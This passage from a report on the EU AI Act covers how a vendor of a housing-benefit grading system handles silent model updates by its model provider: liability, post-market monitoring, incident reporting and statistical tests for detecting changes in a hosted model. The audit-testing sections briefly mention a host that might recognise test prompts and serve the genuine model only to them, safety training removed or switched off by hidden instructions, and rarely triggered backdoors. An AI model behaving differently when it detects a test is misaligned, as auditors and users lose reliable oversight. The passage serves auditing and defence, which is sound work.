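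Medical device regulation is the most developed comparison. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device that uses AI. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and how they are likely to affect the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

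The housing vendor's plan should set strict limits because it would differ from a device manufacturer's plan in two ways. The agency reviews the manufacturer's plan before any patient depends on it, while the housing vendor approves its own. The manufacturer also usually plans changes that it will make itself, such as retraining its model on more scans, whereas the housing vendor has to plan for another company's changes without knowing what they will be.

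Schnurr describes a further problem: updating one system can affect another that uses its output. In the example, a hospital system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its provider recalibrates it under a change plan declared in advance. This makes it more accurate for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. But a ward monitor from another vendor uses the estimates to set how readily it raises an alarm. Because the estimates now mean something slightly different, the monitor may work less well even though nobody has changed it. A change plan for the housing system should therefore list any other software that uses the grades. If the city's case-management software puts "likely" applications first, a model that gives that grade more often will change who waits longest.

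For a single model swap, the simpler way for the vendor to test the new version is to run it on old applications, which affects nobody. Sending it a random tenth of new applications and showing caseworkers its grades is legally riskier. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that such a trial could count as use of the modified system, which would require the new assessment first. Article 60 provides a separate route for real-world tests, with a registered plan, supervision by an authority and the informed consent of the people involved.

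### Older systems that lose their exemption

A new model version can have a much larger effect on a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027, because a significant design change ends the system's exemption under Article 111(2). According to recital 39 in the Official Journal of the European Union, a vendor that makes such a change must comply with all the relevant rules for high-risk systems, including the conformity assessment. The recital mentions no extra time to prepare.

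The article doesn't define a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act describes it as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the tests above should apply. But an older system has never had a conformity assessment in which its provider could have set out planned changes, so it's unclear whether any change plan would count. A model swap may therefore be more likely to require a conformity assessment for an older housing system than for a new one that has a good change plan and stays within its limits.

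Under Recital 39, the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but the recital then refers to "any significant change", which suggests that minor changes do not end it. The vendor could therefore argue that the design is essentially the same if a new version follows the same instructions, returns the same three grades and performs equally well. An authority could answer that the choice of model is the most important design decision in the system. The vendor's argument is reasonable for a minor update but weak for a move to another company's model.

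Schnurr recommends EU guidance on medical-device software as a source of examples, because it lists significant and non-significant changes and includes a decision flowchart. That guidance interprets a transitional rule for older medical devices, so it may be an even better guide to Article 111(2) than to the definition of substantial modification.

Only changes from 2 December 2027 onwards count, so if the vendor knows that its model version will retire in the spring of 2028, it should consider switching in November 2027. If each version lasts 14 months, it would still have to replace the model about twice before August 2030. It could avoid those replacements by using a downloaded model.

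Even if the vendor does not change the design, the exemption lasts only until 2 August 2030, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A comparable system sold only to private insurers could stay outside the Act as long as its design did not change significantly. The deadline applies to both the city and the vendor, so a city with an older system should agree with its vendor well before 2030 on who will prepare the documents.

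### Who made the change?

A person or organisation other than the original provider can become the provider by making a substantial modification. Under *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, any distributor, importer, deployer "or other third-party" takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of the Commission's draft of May 2026, lists the same three situations.

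Suppose the city's housing system lets users choose among four models in its settings, but the vendor has assessed only one. To save money, the city's IT department picks one of the others, and accuracy falls to 80%. Under Article 25(1)(b), the city has probably become the provider and needs its own conformity assessment. If so, the vendor is no longer the provider of that installation, though it must cooperate with the city. A careful vendor would offer only models it had assessed.

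It is much harder to say whether the rule also applies to a model provider that alters a hosted model. Suppose Google's reroute of gemini-2.5-pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash had happened after the high-risk rules began to apply and had made the housing system's grades much less accurate. Google is a third party in the ordinary sense, and Article 25(4) uses the same term for companies that supply models. Article 25(1)(b) doesn't require the third party to know about the system or to intend the result. Google also chose the date and the replacement, and could have returned an error instead of answering the vendor's requests for gemini-2.5-pro with a different model.

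The first reply is that Google changed a model, not a high-risk system. This is not fully convincing, because replacing a system's most important component changes the system, just as a garage that fits different brakes modifies the car. But Google is more like the brake manufacturer, which changes its product for all customers and has never seen this car. One difference favours the vendor, which is that a model provider can change the model inside a system that is already grading applications, whereas a brake manufacturer cannot change brakes that are already on the road.

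A better reply is that the model provider may not know whether a change is substantial, because that depends on what the vendor foresaw in its assessment and how accurate the vendor's system was before. The same reroute may be substantial for the housing system and trivial for a system that sorts police reports. Schnurr points out that providers who sell through an API to many customers may find it impossible to monitor every use. Google would therefore be unable to tell which high-risk systems it had just become responsible for.

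If every harmful update turned the model's supplier into the system's provider, the consequences would also be strange. Under Article 25(2), the initial provider stops being the provider once someone else takes on that role. Google would have to assess a housing-benefit system without its software, instructions or test cases, while the vendor that has all of these would be free of its duties as provider. Applicants would probably be less well protected. Article 25(4) already gives suppliers a lighter duty, to make a written agreement with the system provider, and that paragraph would then matter much less.

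The replies are stronger, especially for aliases and Microsoft's automatic upgrades, where the vendor has chosen a name or setting that allows the change. The case against the model provider is strongest when the provider replaces the model behind a fixed name without consent. Even then, a contract claim or a fine for a missing agreement seems a more suitable remedy than making it the provider of a system it doesn't know. Schnurr raises the question of how changes to a model relate to the high-risk systems built on it but doesn't answer it, and the Commission could settle it with a sentence in its guidelines.

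If the model provider does not become the system's provider, the vendor remains responsible. The definition of substantial modification doesn't depend on who makes the change, so the vendor may need to reassess its system after a change made by another company. The vendor's situation differs from that of the maker of the ward monitor in Schnurr's hospital, whose system got worse although nobody had modified it. The monitor receives data from a separate system with its own conformity assessment, while only the housing vendor has assessed its model for grading benefit applications, as part of its own system.

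### A substantial modification that nobody notices

The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone knows about the change, either. Suppose the vendor first sold its system in January 2028, after a conformity assessment. On 1 March, the model provider changes the model behind a fixed name without telling anyone, and the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. From that day, the city is using a system that nobody has assessed, and the office gets about 160 wrong grades a month instead of 100. If the vendor discovers the change at the end of May, the system will have produced about 180 extra wrong grades, and the vendor's declaration of conformity will have described a different system for three months.

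The vendor has then broken the Act without doing anything. It might avoid a large fine, because Article 99(7) lets authorities consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent. A vendor that reran its tests every week and missed a subtle change would have a much better defence than one that hadn't tested the system since the sale.

The Act doesn't invalidate the city's decisions from those months. Caseworkers made them, and national administrative law determines whether they remain valid. An applicant could raise the missing assessment in an appeal, but would first have to learn that the model had changed.

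Once the vendor has reason to think that the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct the system immediately or to withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform the city. The vendor can return to an assessed version if one is still available, or assess the new one. By then the model provider may already have undone the change that caused the fault, as Anthropic did in 2025. Assessing the faulty version would then be pointless, and the vendor would do better to find the affected applications so that caseworkers can check them again.

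An older system could even lose its exemption this way. The vendor would then be subject to rules for which it had prepared no documents, and it might never be able to establish when they began to apply. From that date, the rules would also have required it to run post-market monitoring, which might have revealed the change.

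## What post-market monitoring can see in ordinary use

Post-market monitoring relies on evidence from real applications. For the housing vendor, this means the grades its system gave, the caseworkers' decisions and any reversals on appeal. If a new model makes more mistakes, this evidence will eventually show it, but a moderate increase can take months or years to distinguish from chance.

### The monitoring plan

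Article 72 requires the system provider to set up monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72*. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, so waiting for complaints is not enough.

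The vendor describes its method in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must exist before the first sale. The Commission must publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act required a binding template by February 2026, but the July 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance. A vendor that wants to sell its system in December 2027 will probably have to draft its plan before it sees the template.

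The quality management standard gives some idea of what the template may contain. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. An earlier draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has separate clauses on the supply chain, changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. It defines monitoring as "repeatedly determining the status" of something, based partly on measurements. Under a similar template, the vendor would have to say what it measures and how often, but might not have to say how it would notice a change made by its model provider.

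The vendor also needs data from the city. Article 72 mentions data "which may be provided by deployers", but does not clearly oblige the city to provide any. The vendor should therefore use the contract to require reports on caseworkers' decisions and appeals. A vendor that sells to the police may still get little data, because the monitoring duty does not cover their sensitive operational data. For example, a vendor whose tool assesses the reliability of evidence may never find out how the investigation ended.

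### Do the logs have to record the model version?

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify situations that may result in a risk or a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the vendor and the city. A new model version may well be a substantial modification, so there is a good argument that the logs have to record it. But the article does not mention the model version. It lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification.

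CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, strengthens the argument. It says logs should let an authority or the provider verify that the system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market". The housing system includes its model, so logs probably could not do this without recording the model version. The draft also has a clause on events that indicate potential substantial modifications. The standards bodies sent the draft out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the standard, which will be voluntary, at the end of May 2027.

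Recording the version works well when the vendor makes the change, but less well when the model provider does. If the housing vendor had logged only the name it requested, its logs would have shown "gemini-2.5-pro" both before and after Google's reroute on 1 December 2026. The vendor should also log any model name returned with the reply. Even then, it has to trust the model provider to report the name correctly, and a serving change doesn't alter the name.

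The vendor could learn more from the model provider's own logs, such as which servers handled its requests. When Anthropic's routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, customers had no record of it on their side. Schnurr notes that a system provider that uses a model through an API typically has no access to the model provider's logs. He suggests that written agreements should cover sharing relevant logs when the system provider suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring.

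The vendor and the city must each keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months is short for housing benefit, because an appeal may take longer than that to decide, and by then the vendor could have deleted the log of the disputed grade. The draft logging standard is stricter where harm is irreversible, requiring logs to last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

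Data protection law limits how long the vendor can keep personal data, and the logs contain people's incomes and family circumstances. The vendor could keep the date, the model version and the grade for several years, and delete the text of the application sooner.

### What the city has to watch for

Under Article 26(5), the city must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and inform the vendor where relevant. The vendor writes those instructions, so it largely decides what the city looks for. If the vendor tells caseworkers to report only crashes, the city could follow the instructions and still miss a fall in accuracy. The instructions would be better if the vendor asked for monthly figures on how many grades caseworkers overruled and how many appeals succeeded.

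The vendor may not know enough about the model to write good instructions. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank on a checklist for recruitment systems built on other companies' models. They conclude in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that system providers have difficulty getting the technical information they need, both before the sale and while the system is in use. The organisation that uses the system may then struggle to oversee it properly. The paper is an analysis of one type of system, not a survey, but the housing vendor depends on its model provider in the same way.

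If the city has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and stop using the system. A caseworker who notices three odd grades in a week probably doesn't have reason to think so yet. She should still report them, because the vendor may be receiving similar reports from other cities.

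Public bodies have not always monitored their algorithms well. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. The problems it found included weak control over performance. Those agencies did not rely on a hosted language model that another company could replace, so monitoring should have been easier for them than for the housing office.

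### Why correct answers come late or never

To measure accuracy, the vendor needs the correct grade for each application. New applications arrive without one, unlike the old applications used in the test before the sale. The vendor can get the correct grade in three ways: from an appeal, the caseworker's decision or a separate check by a reviewer.

Appeals are slow and cover few cases. Suppose caseworkers correct 60 of the 100 wrong grades each month and miss 40. Half of the missed ones lead to wrongful rejections, and a quarter of those applicants appeal and win, which makes five successful appeals a month. If the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 87% and everything else stays the same, there will be six or seven. It would take more than three years to tell this increase apart from chance with reasonable confidence, even if every appeal were decided on the day it was made. The vendor also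 learns almost nothing from appeals about people who got money they were not entitled to, because those people have no reason to appeal.

The caseworker's decision comes much sooner, but she has seen the system's grade before she decides. If she tends to accept it, her decision will agree with the system even when the system is wrong. In the example, caseworkers overrule 60 grades out of 1,000, so the system seems 94% accurate when it is actually 90%. Suppose a new model makes 130 mistakes a month, and they are harder to spot, so caseworkers catch only 46% of them. Caseworkers would again overrule about 60 grades, and the system would still seem 94% accurate.

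For some public-sector systems, the correct answer may never be known. An asylum authority that rejects an application often does not find out whether the applicant was in danger at home. If a court tool suggests that a precedent applies and the judge agrees, this does not prove that the suggestion was right. Even the housing system's "unclear" grade can be hard to check afterwards, because once the applicant has sent in the missing payslip, a reviewer needs the file as it was on the day of the grade.

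The mix of applicants changes too. Suppose the system grades 93% of employees' applications correctly but only 78% of those from self-employed people, who make up a fifth of applicants. Its overall accuracy is then 90%. If a change in the benefit rules raises the self-employed share to two fifths, accuracy falls to 87% although the model is the same. A vendor that looked only at overall accuracy might wrongly suspect a model change and spend weeks asking its model provider about it. It could also miss a real decline in the model if the mix of applications became easier at the same time.

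The vendor can deal with this by comparing results within each group, but then it has fewer cases to compare.

### How many checked cases it takes

Suppose the city does the job properly. An experienced reviewer grades a random sample of applications without seeing the system's grades, and the vendor compares the two. The vendor wants to know how many cases it needs before it can tell a real fall in accuracy from bad luck. A standard formula gives the approximate answer:

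n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of checked cases needed in each period, before and after the change. The old accuracy is p₁ and the new accuracy is p₂. The value of z₁ depends on how many false alarms the vendor will accept, and is 1.96 for a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. The value of z₂ depends on how reliably the vendor wants to detect a real fall, and is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection.

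For a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, the first part of the formula is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. The part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1131 = 0.2031. The squared difference in accuracy is 0.03², or 0.0009. So n is 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770.

The table shows how long it would take to collect that many cases after the change if the office receives 1,000 applications a month.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Checked cases needed before, and again after | Time if the city checks every case | Time if it checks a tenth | Time for a group making up 5% of applicants, if it checks every case |
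|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 6 days | 2 months | 4 months |
| 84% | 490 | 2 weeks | 5 months | 10 months |
| 87% | 1,770 | Nearly 2 months | 18 months | 3 years |
| 89% | 14,750 | 15 months | 12 years | 25 years |

Monitoring can therefore catch a collapse in accuracy fairly quickly, but a fall of three percentage points is much harder to detect. If the city checks a tenth of its cases, the model may be close to retirement before the vendor can show that it was worse than the one it replaced. The office would have received about 540 extra wrong grades in those 18 months. A vendor that kept its logs for only six months would also have deleted most of the evidence.

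If a reviewer needs half an hour per application, checking all 1,770 would take 885 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. That would defeat the purpose of the system, which the city bought to save staff time.

The vendor can reduce these figures somewhat. If it looks only for a fall in accuracy, it needs about 1,400 cases instead of 1,770. If it tested the old version on many thousands of applications before the sale, it needs fewer than 1,000 new ones, provided the old applications resemble the current ones. Pooling cases from several customers helps most. If 20 cities of the same size use the same model version and each checks a tenth of its cases, the vendor gets 2,000 checked cases a month and could detect the fall in less than a month.

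An 80% chance of detection means that the vendor would miss one such fall in five. If it tests each month's results separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it also has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can use statistical methods designed for repeated checks, such as the control charts that factories use, but it should choose the method and alarm threshold in the plan, before seeing any results.

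Small groups are the most worrying case because a new model can perform much worse for one of them while overall accuracy hardly changes. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% for a group that makes up 5% of applicants, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. The table shows that the city would need four months to detect this drop even if it checked every application from that group.

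The city also has to know who belongs to the group. Applicants state whether they are self-employed, but data on ethnicity and disability have special legal protection. Article 4a, added by the July 2026 amendments, allows providers and deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to the text reproduced by Future of Life Institute. One condition is that nobody else gets access to the data. The city could therefore calculate the results for disabled applicants itself and send the vendor only the totals.

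### Signals that arrive sooner

Some signs of a change need no correct answers, so the vendor can collect them for every application at almost no cost.

| Signal | How soon it can appear | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format errors, such as a reply that is not one of the three grades | The same day | A model that follows the instructions differently | A model that keeps to the format but grades worse |
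| Cases the model declines to answer | Days, if there are many | A new filter or a more cautious model | Rare cases, such as applications that mention violence |
| The share of each grade | About a month for a shift of five percentage points | A model that is stricter, more lenient or less decisive | Mistakes that cancel each other out |
| Grades that caseworkers overrule | Weeks to months | Mistakes that caseworkers recognise | Mistakes they accept |

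Format errors are the clearest signal because they are normally rare. If the system usually gets one unusable reply a month and suddenly gets 20 in a day, something has changed. The vendor's software should not silently repeat the request until it gets a usable grade, because the vendor would then miss the errors.

The share of applications given each grade is useful for detecting larger shifts. Suppose the system normally grades 20% of applications "unclear", and a new model raises this to 25%. By the same formula, the vendor needs about 1,090 applications from before the change and another 1,090 from after it, each just over a month's worth, and nobody has to check them. The result would not show whether the new grades were better or worse. The new model would be an improvement if the old one had been guessing when a document was missing. The increase might also have come from more students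 applying in September with incomplete files.

A model can also get worse without changing the shares. If it wrongly moves 15 applications a month from "likely" to "unlikely" and another 15 from "unlikely" to "likely", the totals stay the same, but accuracy falls by three percentage points and 15 more people a month risk losing money they are entitled to.

Overruled grades are more closely related to accuracy, and there is some evidence from a public authority that staff overrule more often when a system is faulty. Child-protection hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a computed risk score for each referral, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's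 approval to overrule it. The staff had other information about the family, which probably helped. The housing caseworkers have the whole file, so they might do equally well if they have time to read it.

Overruled grades are still a weaker signal than a proper check. If caseworkers catch 60% of wrong grades both before and after the change, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% raises the number they overrule from 60 to 78 a month. The vendor would need about three months to distinguish this rise from chance, compared with nearly two if a reviewer checked every case. But the office produces these figures anyway, so using them takes much less work than checking a tenth of cases for 18 months.

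The number of overruled grades may fall because the model has improved, but it may also fall because two caseworkers are ill and the others are rushing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to the system and oversee it. For the housing system, it would help to log whether the caseworker opened the application before accepting the grade. The city would have to handle such logs carefully, since they also record how its employees work.

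People may also notice things that none of these figures measure. In Ferrario's invented hospital, a review of patients' charts found that the updated system's explanations no longer helped doctors explain decisions to families, even though its accuracy was stable. The housing office could get similar information by asking its caseworkers once a month whether the grades seem different. This would cost nothing, but some caseworkers might well imagine differences after a news report about a new model.

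A vendor with a small budget should probably log all four signals, have a reviewer check about 100 random applications a month and combine the results from all its customers. It could use the signals to decide when to look more closely, and the checked cases to see whether accuracy had fallen. It could then test the model directly by sending probes or rerunning a reference set of old applications.

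### From an alarm to a correction

Suppose after two months caseworkers are overruling noticeably more grades. The vendor has to decide whether this already gives it reason to think the system no longer conforms to the Act, which would trigger its duty of correction under Article 20. The rise may not be enough by itself, because a new group of caseworkers could have caused it, but doing nothing would be hard to defend. A sensible plan would require the vendor to test the system within a few days of an alarm and to treat a failed test as a reason to act.

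If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the European Commission's *Article 20* further requires the vendor to investigate the causes immediately, together with the city if the city reported the problem, and to inform the market surveillance authority. The vendor can establish fairly easily that the grades have got worse, but finding out why is much harder if the cause is on the model provider's servers. The vendor would have to ask the provider, and under the Code of Practice an answer about the model can take 14 days.

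The city does not have to wait for the explanation before it switches the grades off.

### Serious-incident reports

Article 73 requires system providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incidents happened. A fall in accuracy is not a serious incident in itself. Under the Act's definition, quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), an incident or malfunction must "directly or indirectly" lead to one of several kinds of harm, including death, serious harm to a person's health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

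The last of these seems most likely in the housing office. EU law prohibits discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin in social protection and access to housing. If a new model graded applications from people with foreign names more harshly, and the office rejected them as a result, that could well be a serious incident. The word "indirectly" also matters because a caseworker makes the final decision. If a family lost its home after a wrongful rejection and the father became seriously ill, his illness could still count, even though several people's decisions came between it and the model's grade.

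According to the text published by the European Commission, the vendor must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after it or the city learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The vendor can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

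These deadlines start when someone becomes aware of the incident, so they do not speed up its discovery. A person who receives an unjustified rejection usually cannot tell that a model change was involved. Discrimination is especially hard to recognise from a single case, because each rejection may look plausible until someone compares it with others.

After reporting, the vendor must investigate, assess the risk and correct the system. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It should therefore tell them before switching back to an older model version, though a same-day email could be enough.

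Article 73 places no such restriction on the model provider, which could change the model again while the vendor and the authority were still investigating what had gone wrong. Schnurr points out that the article also creates no duty for suppliers to cooperate in an investigation, so any such duty has to come from the written agreement under Article 25(4).

Model providers may also hear about similar faults from other customers. Schnurr suggests that model providers should tell system providers about serious incidents in other systems that use the same model. He also raises the idea of a shared database of AI incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity. Sharing reports could particularly help to detect faults that affect small groups. One housing office might see two suspicious rejections of disabled applicants in a month and not recognise a pattern, but 50 such offices using the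 same model would together see 100.

Until such a database exists, the vendor has to preserve its own evidence. On the day it suspects a fault, it should rerun the disputed applications several times and save every reply with the date and the model name, because the model that produced the grades may be gone a week later.

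## Tests that detect a change in a hosted model from outside

The housing vendor can check the hosted model for changes before wrong grades pile up. It sends the model its own prompts and compares the replies with those it collected when it trusted the model. This change-detection test doesn't need real applicants or correct answers, and the cheapest kind costs about 14 cents a year to run every hour. It can show that the replies have changed, but usually not whether the grades have become worse.

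### Two samples of replies

The vendor can test for a change by collecting one sample of replies at a trusted time, such as the week of its conformity assessment, and another today. It needs samples because a model's replies are partly random, so two single replies can differ even if the model has not changed. Each reply to a prompt is one draw from a probability distribution over all possible replies, and the vendor can use a two-sample test to judge whether both samples could have come from the same distribution.

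In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) compare P, the distribution of a hosted language model's replies at the trusted time, with Q, the distribution today. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that P = Q for the chosen prompts. The vendor sets the false-alarm rate, the chance of reporting a change when there is none, usually at 5% or 1%. The test's power, its chance of detecting a real change, rises with the size of the change and the number of replies.

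If the model's weights are public, the vendor can instead take the trusted sample from a copy on its own machine. The test then shows whether a hosting company runs the published model unaltered.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The vendor needs a single number for how far apart the two samples are. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, k, a function that measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are:

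MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the trusted time, z and z′ are two replies from today, and E is the average over all such pairs. The first two terms measure how similar replies are within each sample, and the last term measures similarity across the samples. If nothing has changed, an old reply resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the terms cancel.

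Suppose the vendor sends the same borderline application ten times at the trusted time and gets "unclear" eight times and "likely" twice. Today it gets each grade five times. Let k be 1 if two grades match and 0 if they don't. Of the 45 pairs of old replies, 29 match, or 0.644. Of the 45 pairs of new replies, 20 match, or 0.444. Of the 100 pairs with one old and one new reply, 50 match, or 0.5. The estimated MMD is 0.644 + 0.444 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.089.

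The vendor can use a permutation test to judge whether 0.089 is large. This means shuffling the 20 replies, splitting them into two groups of ten and recalculating the MMD, many times over. About 35% of the shuffles would give a value of at least 0.089, so the difference could easily be chance. If the vendor had collected 100 replies each time and found the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would give a value at least as large as the one observed.

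For longer replies, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token. "The rent is high" and "The rent was high" match at three of four positions. They tested this measure on 25 prompts that asked a model to continue Wikipedia passages, with ten replies per prompt of up to 50 tokens each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4% against models that ran at lower numerical precision or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Power was much lower for the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

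The test could also detect fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. After one pass through 1,000 examples, it already detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code unrelated to the prompts. A vendor testing with its own prompts may therefore detect an update that the model provider made for quite different customers.

Many APIs return only text, not separate tokens, which makes the comparison harder. With text alone, the test always detected a switch from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to a model from another family. It detected a switch to the larger Llama 3.1 70B in 75% of trials, and a switch to a version stored in 8-bit numbers in 7%, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

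### Betting on a score

Sometimes the vendor cares about only one property of the replies, such as how often the model answers "unclear". *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this situation. A function scores each reply from 0 to 1, and the test compares the old and new scores one prompt at a time. The vendor can stop testing as soon as the evidence of a change is strong enough.

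The method treats the test as a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

(1 + ϕ(b) − ϕ(b′)) / e^ε

where b is the old model's score, b′ is the new model's score, and ϕ is a function that a small neural network learns from the earlier prompts. The tolerance, ε, sets how much change the vendor will accept. If the model has stayed within that tolerance, no strategy can make the bettor's expected wealth grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Raising the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or below, however often the vendor looks at the result.

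In a simplified example, ε is 0 and ϕ is fixed at 0 for "unclear" and 0.4 for the other grades. Wealth is then multiplied by 1.4 whenever only the new model answers "unclear" and by 0.6 whenever only the old one does. Otherwise it stays the same. Nine cases of the first kind in a row would bring it to 20.7 and raise the alarm.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open-weight models to different degrees, then ran the test using the toxicity of the replies as the score. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs, using at most 2,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. In a translation experiment, they set the tolerance to the difference in quality that a better-worded prompt would make. The test then detected a switch to a stronger model in nearly every run after about 100 prompts.

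The tolerance would help the housing vendor, which doesn't want an alarm for every trivial serving change. But the vendor has to choose the right score in advance, and the test can miss isolated changes such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

### Comparing with a local copy

A vendor that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can compare the hosted model with a copy it runs itself. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the host. The vendor generates 100 replies to the same prompt locally, then scores every reply by how improbable its tokens are under the local copy. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank, where rank 1 is the local copy's most probable choice.

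Next, the vendor finds where the host's reply falls among the 100 local ones. If 70 local replies have a lower score, its position is 0.7. If both models are the same, these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. The test measures their departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position. With four prompts, evenly spread positions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the vendor found 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, ω² would be about 0.38. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is roughly 0.46, so these four results would not be enough to prove a change, even though all the positions are in the upper half.

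Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, which look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest host might recognise artificial test prompts and send them to the genuine model. The host might also replace the model for only some requests, so they averaged the test's power (its chance of detecting a replacement) over every share of replaced requests, from none to all. On this measure, where 1 is the maximum, the test scored 0.39 to 0.64 for models stored in 4-bit numbers and about 0.9 for hidden instructions that switched off a model's safety rules. It mostly missed models stored in 8-bit numbers, scoring 0.05 to 0.13.

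This test can't help a vendor that uses Claude, Gemini or GPT-6, because nobody outside those companies can run a local copy.

### Tracking token probabilities

Suppose a serving change lowers the probability of one reply from 48% to 47%. By the formula in the previous section, the vendor would need about 39,000 replies from before and as many from after to detect the change. It would need far fewer if it could see the probabilities. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities) of the five to 20 most likely tokens.

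Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They do this ten times at the trusted time and ten times later. The log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even for an unchanged model, so they take the average for each token and calculate

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the old and new averages for token i. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.52 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, S is (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06. A permutation test again shows whether that is more than chance.

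A single-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because retraining a model, or storing its weights with fewer digits, typically alters all of the weights and so shifts the model's replies to almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved the results by only about one percentage point.

The TinyChange benchmark compares methods for detecting changes in a model. It creates 58 slightly altered variants of an open-weight model, for example by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, setting some weights to zero or adding random noise. The comparison used five models with up to 8 billion weights. Success is measured by AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

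| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice questions on algebra | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the removal of about 0.1% of the weights. All the methods had more trouble with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that alters a model much less. Chauvin and colleagues designed both the winning method and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful. However, the difference in cost is too large to be an artefact of the benchmark.

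The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Of 710 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one company) that responded on the gateway OpenRouter, only 164, or 23%, returned them. A company can also make such tests more expensive by requiring a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

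### Border inputs

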